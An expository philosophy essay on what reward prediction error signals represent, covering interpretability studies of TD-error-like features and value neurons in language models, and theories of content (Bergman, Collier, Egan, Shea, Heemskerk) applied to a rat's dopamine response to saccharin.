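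In one task, Llama chose left or right twice and received a reward only after the second choice. A learner that takes future rewards into account fitted Llama's choices better than one that considers only immediate rewards. The team then trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that separate a model's internal activity into simpler features. One feature's activity correlated with the fitted learner's TD errors at r = 0.58, which leaves about two-thirds of the variation in the feature unexplained.

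The team also switched off this feature, which made Llama's choices worse and less like those of the TD learner. Switching off the feature with the lowest correlation did not make the choices less like the TD learner's. Setting the TD-like feature to a strongly negative value weakened the later activity that tracked values and errors. Llama therefore uses the feature, or something closely tied to it, when it learns from the prompt.

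These results are better evidence about content than a correlation alone, because on a consumer-based theory a signal must have a use to have content. They don't show that the rest of the network uses the feature as an error of a particular size. A more specific test would set the feature to +0.4 after an action and check whether Llama's estimate for that action rose in proportion.

A second task makes it unclear whose error the feature represents. Llama read the moves and rewards of a separate program learning to cross a five-by-five grid, and predicted the program's next move. Some of Llama's features correlated with the program's TD errors at 0.75 or more, and switching off four of them made Llama's predictions worse. Such a feature could represent an error in the program's estimates, or an error in Llama's own estimates from the same rewards. An experimenter could separate the two by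 showing Llama a program with an unusual learning rule, such as one that ignores every second reward.

A third task involved no reward. Llama read a list of 401 names produced by a random walk around a network of linked points, and had to predict each next name. One feature correlated at 0.60 with a TD error about which points would come up later, while the strongest correlation with ordinary surprise at the next name was 0.18. Switching that feature off reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. This resembles the generalized account of dopamine, on which errors can concern sights and sounds as well as reward. But the team trained separate autoencoders for each task, so the results don't show that the same feature signals both errors about reward and errors about other things.

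Such a signal still needs an estimate to correct, and Llama's weights don't change as it reads. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how a network could manage this. With suitable weights, each layer of a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can carry out one round of TD learning on the examples in the prompt:

w ← w + Σ (r + γw·φ′ − w·φ)φ

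Here φ lists the features of a state, φ′ lists those of the next state, and w·φ is the estimated value. Each layer passes a corrected w to the next, so the estimate exists only while the network processes the prompt. This proves that such a mechanism is possible, but Demircan and colleagues say they do not yet know which circuits produce the errors in Llama.

No designer intended Llama's TD-like features to represent anything. On Butlin's account, their function would be whatever effect led training to preserve them, presumably better text prediction. They might, for example, have helped to predict what a disappointed character does next. In the choice task, though, Llama uses them to get rewards. Their content may therefore concern learners described in text, if we go by training history, or Llama's own prospects, if we go by present use.

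Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for such signals in models that solve mathematics problems. They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer would be correct. Less than 1% of the individual units were enough for this, and the team called them value neurons. They then silenced the top 1% in a single layer of a model that normally solved 75.2% of the problems in a standard test:

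| Layer | Value neurons silenced | Same number of random neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |

Silencing the layer 2 neurons hardly affected two tests of factual recall, raising one score by 3.6 points and lowering the other by 3. Xu and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with units with unusually large activity. Silencing such units might disrupt long reasoning for reasons unrelated to value. The model may also need the chosen neurons for the reasoning itself rather than for evaluating how well it is going.

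The team also looked for what they called dopamine neurons. After each paragraph of a solution, they had the model finish the problem many times and measured how often it succeeded. If the success rate rose from 0.3 to 0.8 after a paragraph, the TD error was 0.5 (with γ at 1). A second probe learned to predict these errors, again from a small set of neurons. One neuron's activity peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a logical mistake. Silencing value neurons in earlier layers made the dopamine neurons much worse at predicting the errors, while silencing random neurons had little effect.

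These errors measure changes in the model's actual chance of success, not in its own estimate of that chance. If a model made a mistake without noticing it, its actual chance would fall at once but its estimate would not, so an experimenter could check which of the two the neurons follow. The team trained and tested the probe only on changes larger than 0.3, so the results also don't show whether the neurons register smaller errors.

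Xu and colleagues then used the signal to guide a search. At each paragraph, the model wrote four possible continuations, and a search program kept the one that the dopamine probe scored highest. Across three models, this solved an average of 72.3% of the problems, compared with 66.1% when the program chose at random. The signal clearly carries useful information about progress, but this result doesn't show that the model itself uses it, because the researchers added the search program. An experimenter could test whether the model does by raising the dopamine neurons' activity just after a faulty step and seeing whether the model became less likely to go back and correct it.

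## Whether a single answer is needed

Llama's error-like features might be about the characters in a text or about Llama's own prospects, and a rat's dopamine burst might be about sweetness or about food. Most philosophers think a theory of content is at fault if it leaves such questions open. A few think it is a mistake to look for a single content.

A hungry rat drinks from a new bottle, having predicted no reward from it. The bottle contains saccharin, which is sweet but not nutritious, and the rat's dopamine neurons fire a burst. Neander ties content to what a mechanism can respond to, so on her account the burst correctly represents sweetness, while on Millikan's it represents food and is mistaken.

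### A range of contents

Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, starts from the long dispute about what the frog's brain state represents. Philosophers disagree about how to derive a single content for the state and about which content a successful theory should deliver. But nobody thinks the state represents air-gun pellets or distant helicopters. The serious proposals range from what the frog can detect to what benefits it. The frog tracks small, dark, moving things in order to track flies, and tracks flies in order to track food. Bergman concludes that the state has no more precise content than this range, a position he calls indeterminacy realism.

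On the simple version of teleosemantics that Bergman uses, a condition belongs to the range if it passes two tests. It must help explain how earlier signals of this type benefited the animal, and it must differ from one signal in the system to another. The presence of oxygen fails the second test because every signal depended on it equally.

Bergman doesn't discuss dopamine, but the tests are easy to apply to it. Bursts helped the rat's ancestors when something sweet arrived, when it contained usable energy, and when their bodies needed that energy. The range for a burst of 1 would therefore run from "this was sweeter than predicted, by 1" to "this restored the body's balance more than predicted, by 1". The range excludes the amount of reward alone, because the same reward produces bursts of different sizes, and it excludes saccharin, because saccharin never fed the rat's ancestors.

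A signal with a range of contents can still be wrong. In a sequel, Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, treats each content in the range as a separate standard, so that a signal can be correct in one respect and mistaken in another:

| Event, when the rat predicted nothing | Correct about sweetness? | Correct about energy? |
|---|---|---|
| Burst at sugar water | yes | yes |
| Burst at saccharin | yes | no |
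| Dopamine response to glucose infused into the stomach | no | yes |
| Burst that light triggers while mouth and stomach are empty | no | no |

Bergman also says that correctness comes in degrees, which is harder to make sense of. With two contents in the range, the burst in response to saccharin is half right. If we add the restored balance as a third content, the burst is only a third right, although nothing about the rat has changed.

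Many philosophers think that a representation is correct only if it is true, and that nothing can be partly true. Bergman replies that perhaps only sentence-like representations can be true, or that truth belongs to each of a signal's contents rather than to the signal itself. He admits that he would then need to explain how people can call a representation true.

The sequel proposes two criteria for judging an indeterminate theory that also apply to any other theory of content. *Theoretical adequacy* requires that contents play the roles people expect of them, which are to set a standard for error, make sense of behaviour, and specify what a signal indicates. *Extensional adequacy* requires that the theory account for the contents people actually attribute.

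On the first criterion, a range may do better than a single content. In the earlier example of the ancestors' 100 sweet meals, only some meals contained sugar, but a meal with sugar increased fitness more than the average meal did. Sweetness therefore better describes what the burst indicates, while sugar better explains why acting on it increased fitness. Someone who knows both contents knows more about the burst than someone who knows only one.

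On the second criterion, the range of contents explains why a taste researcher and a feeding researcher might describe the same burst differently, but not why each would name only one content. Bergman suggests that a single content is a convenient shorthand for the range.

Learning can narrow the range of possible contents. Bergman imagines a frog that learns to ignore dark specks that follow the pop of an air gun. If the frog's state represented dark specks, this learning would make the frog worse at detecting them, which seems the wrong description of a frog that has become better at finding food. Similarly, saccharin evoked less dopamine in animals that had drunk it before. This change looks like an improvement if the signal represents energy, but a decline if it represents sweetness. Schulte pointed out to Bergman that the content might change during learning, so the argument isn't conclusive.

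### Why the comparison with vagueness fails

In 2021 Bergman defended indeterminacy by comparing it with vagueness. The word "bald" has no exact boundary, but people communicate well with it because its possible meanings fall within limits. For example, none of them applies to a man with a full head of hair. A signal with a limited range of contents could be useful in the same way.

Bergman dropped the comparison in the sequel. A list of precise contents for "tall", such as "at least 179.9 cm" and "at least 180 cm", would need a first and a last entry, but there seems to be no sharp line between heights that could count as the minimum and heights that couldn't. Using several lists doesn't make a list's boundaries less sharp. A burst that met the conditions for both the lists "sweetness, energy" and "energy, balance" would have all three contents.

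Bergman now thinks Millikan probably has a better account of vagueness. On her account, people can successfully call someone "tall" who is close enough to a clear case, and "close enough" is itself vague. For any exact height, it is unsettled whether that height is the minimum for "tall". The dopamine burst, by contrast, definitely meets the theory's conditions for several contents. Bergman's position is still coherent after this change, but it has lost its most familiar example, so the case for it depends more on the two criteria.

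### Different contents for different explanations

Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, also accepts more than one content, but denies that this is indeterminacy. His example is a group of cells in the toad's visual system that fire at anything worm-shaped that moves lengthwise, even a red earthworm that toads find distasteful. He assigns these cells both the content "worm-shaped thing", which explains how the visual circuit works, and the content "prey", which explains what problem the circuit solves and why the toad snaps.

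Collier argues that the toad's cells have two functions, and so two contents rather than the single content "worm-shaped thing or prey". Collier imagines toads that detect prey by its brown colour, in a place where all prey is brown and nothing else is. These toads catch exactly as much as ordinary toads, so selection could favour one kind over the other only because its detector took fewer resources to build and run. Catching prey and detecting it by its shape therefore contribute separately to fitness. The same could be true of dopamine. A rat that could detect sugar only in its gut might find the same food, but the signal would come later than one from the tongue.

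Applied to the rat, this approach matches contents to explanations:

| What needs explaining | Content of the burst | At saccharin |
|---|---|---|
| Why the neurons fired | this was sweeter than predicted | correct |
| Why a synapse (a connection between nerve cells) changed | the reward input exceeded the stored estimate | correct |
| Why the rat chose left next time | the left bottle was worth more to the rat than predicted | correct, if the rat values the drink that highly |
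| Why the mechanism evolved | more usable energy arrived than predicted | mistaken |

On this view, a neuroscientist who says that dopamine encodes reward prediction error is mainly answering the question about the synapse. A colleague who says that dopamine signals food could be explaining why the mechanism evolved, in which case the two don't disagree.

But matching contents to explanations doesn't end every dispute. Collier and an economist would both be explaining the rat's choice of the left bottle, yet they would assign the burst different contents. Collier, following Price, holds that content explains behaviour by showing what would make the behaviour appropriate. For a hungry rat, going left is appropriate only if there is food on the left, so the burst should be about food and is mistaken. An economist would explain the choice by what the rat prefers, which makes the burst correct.

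Collier's reason for giving the toad's cells a second content also applies less well to dopamine. Those cells connect directly to the system that controls prey-catching, and the toad uses their signal for nothing else. Human cells that respond to red may have evolved to help find ripe fruit, but Collier sees no need to say that they represent fruit, because people use colour for many purposes. Dopamine likewise reaches many parts of the brain, and no fixed action follows a burst. A defender of a second content for dopamine could answer that a burst does have one regular effect, changing stored estimates.

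### Content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan agrees that researchers can choose different contents for different purposes, but doubts that the signal has any content apart from those purposes. In *Precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she says that a computational theory describes a causal process by matching physical states to mathematical quantities. In an adding machine, for example, some states correspond to the numbers added and others to their sum. For an animal, the theory also includes facts about what normally accompanies these states in its surroundings. Egan thinks this is enough to explain the animal's success. In her view, saying that a state represents an edge or a fly adds a *gloss*, an informal description that suits the researcher's purposes.

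In a comment on her own article, Egan applies this to the frog. A researcher might choose "fly" to explain the frog's role in its habitat, "food" to explain what keeps it alive, and "small dark moving thing" to explain how the mechanism works. Collier would accept much the same list, but thinks the functions behind these contents exist whether or not anyone asks about them. For Egan, a state can be accurate or inaccurate only relative to a gloss. Someone studying nutrition could therefore count the rat's burst at saccharin as a mistake, while someone studying taste could count it as accurate, and no further fact would make one of them right and the other wrong.

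On this view, the claim that dopamine encodes reward prediction error has two parts. The first, that the neurons' firing corresponds to a subtraction, is part of the theory, and experiments like Bayer and Glimcher's can test it. The second, that the quantity involved is juice, sweetness or food, is a gloss. But the same errors fit many ways of dividing reward from value, so even the theory may leave open which quantities the neurons subtract. Egan could accept this, since she sees little point in asking whether a structure really represents particular mathematical quantities.

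Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, replies that causes determine content, regardless of what a researcher wants to explain. He describes a rat that finds food by setting off from a certain place in a maze. A cell in its brain fires at that place, and the firing also correlates with a black dot on the floor there, but only the rat's location helps to cause its success. Similarly, the frog stays alive because it eats a fly, not because the fly is black. An object tips the scales because of its mass rather than its volume, even if heavier objects are usually bigger.

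In the saccharin case, this seems to make the burst a mistake for everyone, because energy, not sweetness, kept the rat's ancestors alive. But Shea counts learning as well as natural selection among the processes that stabilise behaviour. This rat's habit of going left persists because of sweetness, since the bottle contains no energy. If the content depends on what stabilised the habit, the burst is correct. Shea could answer that the burst is part of the learning mechanism, which natural selection stabilised. He accepts that some indeterminacy remains in the frog's case, where the cause of survival might be a fly or, more broadly, a flying nutritious object.

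A different objection to Egan's view concerns how researchers identify signals. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, point out that neuroscientists pick out a signal from brain activity by looking for something that correlates with a variable such as a cue or a reward, then refine the signal and its supposed content together. This happened in the dispute about dopamine ramps, where researchers had to decide whether the signal was the neurons' firing or the local release of dopamine, and their view of what it represented affected the decision. Mace and Roskies conclude that Egan can't treat the signal as real and its content as optional. Their argument gives content a place in the science, but it doesn't show that any signal has only one content.

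Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, defends appeals to content by citing a study of face recognition in monkeys. Chang and Tsao found that some cells respond mainly to a face's shape and others to features such as skin texture. Both kinds perform the same mathematical operation, so the researchers could distinguish them only by what they respond to. Dopamine neurons might be similar. If one group calculated errors about taste and another about nutrients, both would use the same formula, but exchanging their inputs would change what the rat learned.

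Heemskerk requires content to be precise enough for the explanation, but not unique. He limits content to what other parts of the brain can extract from the signal. A toad may eat better when flies are present, but if its brain can extract only the presence of black dots, the signal isn't about flies. By this standard the burst at saccharin is probably correct, because the areas that receive the burst could not use it to tell saccharin from sugar. Shea and Heemskerk both reject the idea that content is only a gloss, yet the same burst seems to be correct on Heemskerk's theory and incorrect on Shea's.

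### Too many ways to be right

Allowing several contents can make errors too easy to explain away. Suppose a neuroscientist claims that dopamine represents energy and then records a burst in response to saccharin. She could say that this burst was about sweetness. If the neurons later did not respond to another sweet drink, she could say that they were tracking energy after all. No recording would count against her claim unless she had said beforehand which content she was testing and what it was meant to explain.

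The light-triggered burst in a rat with an empty mouth and stomach is mistaken in every respect, as long as the range of contents Bergman proposes doesn't extend into the nervous system. But his simple theory also allows the frog's state to represent the image on its retina, and he does not decide whether to accept that result or change the theory. If the rat's burst could likewise represent activity in the taste nerve, stimulating that nerve would produce a burst that was correct in one respect.

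Contrived contents are a more serious threat. The content "usable energy, or saccharin in a laboratory" fits every burst that helped the rat's ancestors as well as "usable energy" does, because those ancestors never lived in a laboratory. If the range included this content, the burst at saccharin would be correct in that respect too. Bergman excludes such contents by assuming a distinction between natural and contrived resemblances, which he thinks philosophers also need for many other problems.

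The puzzle behind this example comes from Saul Kripke. Suppose someone has never added a number larger than 57. Everything they have done so far fits addition, but it also fits a rule that gives 5 whenever a number is larger than 57. What makes it true that they meant addition? Papic, in *The Persistence of Indeterminacy*, applies this challenge to three kinds of current theory and finds that none of them meets it:

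- Some theories hold that a word gets its reference through direct causal contact with a thing. But many properties of the thing play a part in that contact, and the theory needs exactly one.
- Teleosemantics explains how error is possible, but still doesn't settle which link in the causal chain a state represents, or which property of the thing at that link.
- Other theories base content on conscious experience. Suppose someone looks along a row of colours and reports that each neighbouring pair looks the same, although the first and last look different. If these reports settle what the experiences represent, the first and last contents must be both the same and different.

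The last case suggests that indeterminacy isn't just a problem for biological theories of content. However, Papic interprets Kripke's argument as showing that nobody has yet explained what fixes content, which leaves room for a future theory to succeed. The repeated failures are therefore some evidence for Bergman's view, but we would also expect them if contents were determinate and the theories incomplete.

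If a signal has several contents, it is harder to claim that it was simply false, because it may be false about one thing and true about another. We can still explain why a hungry rat goes back to a bottle that cannot feed it by saying that the burst was false about energy. But that is not enough for the evidential reading of reward, on which the rat pursues a single quantity. Anyone who says that the saccharin misled the rat has to choose whether the rat's estimate for the left bottle is about sweetness or energy.
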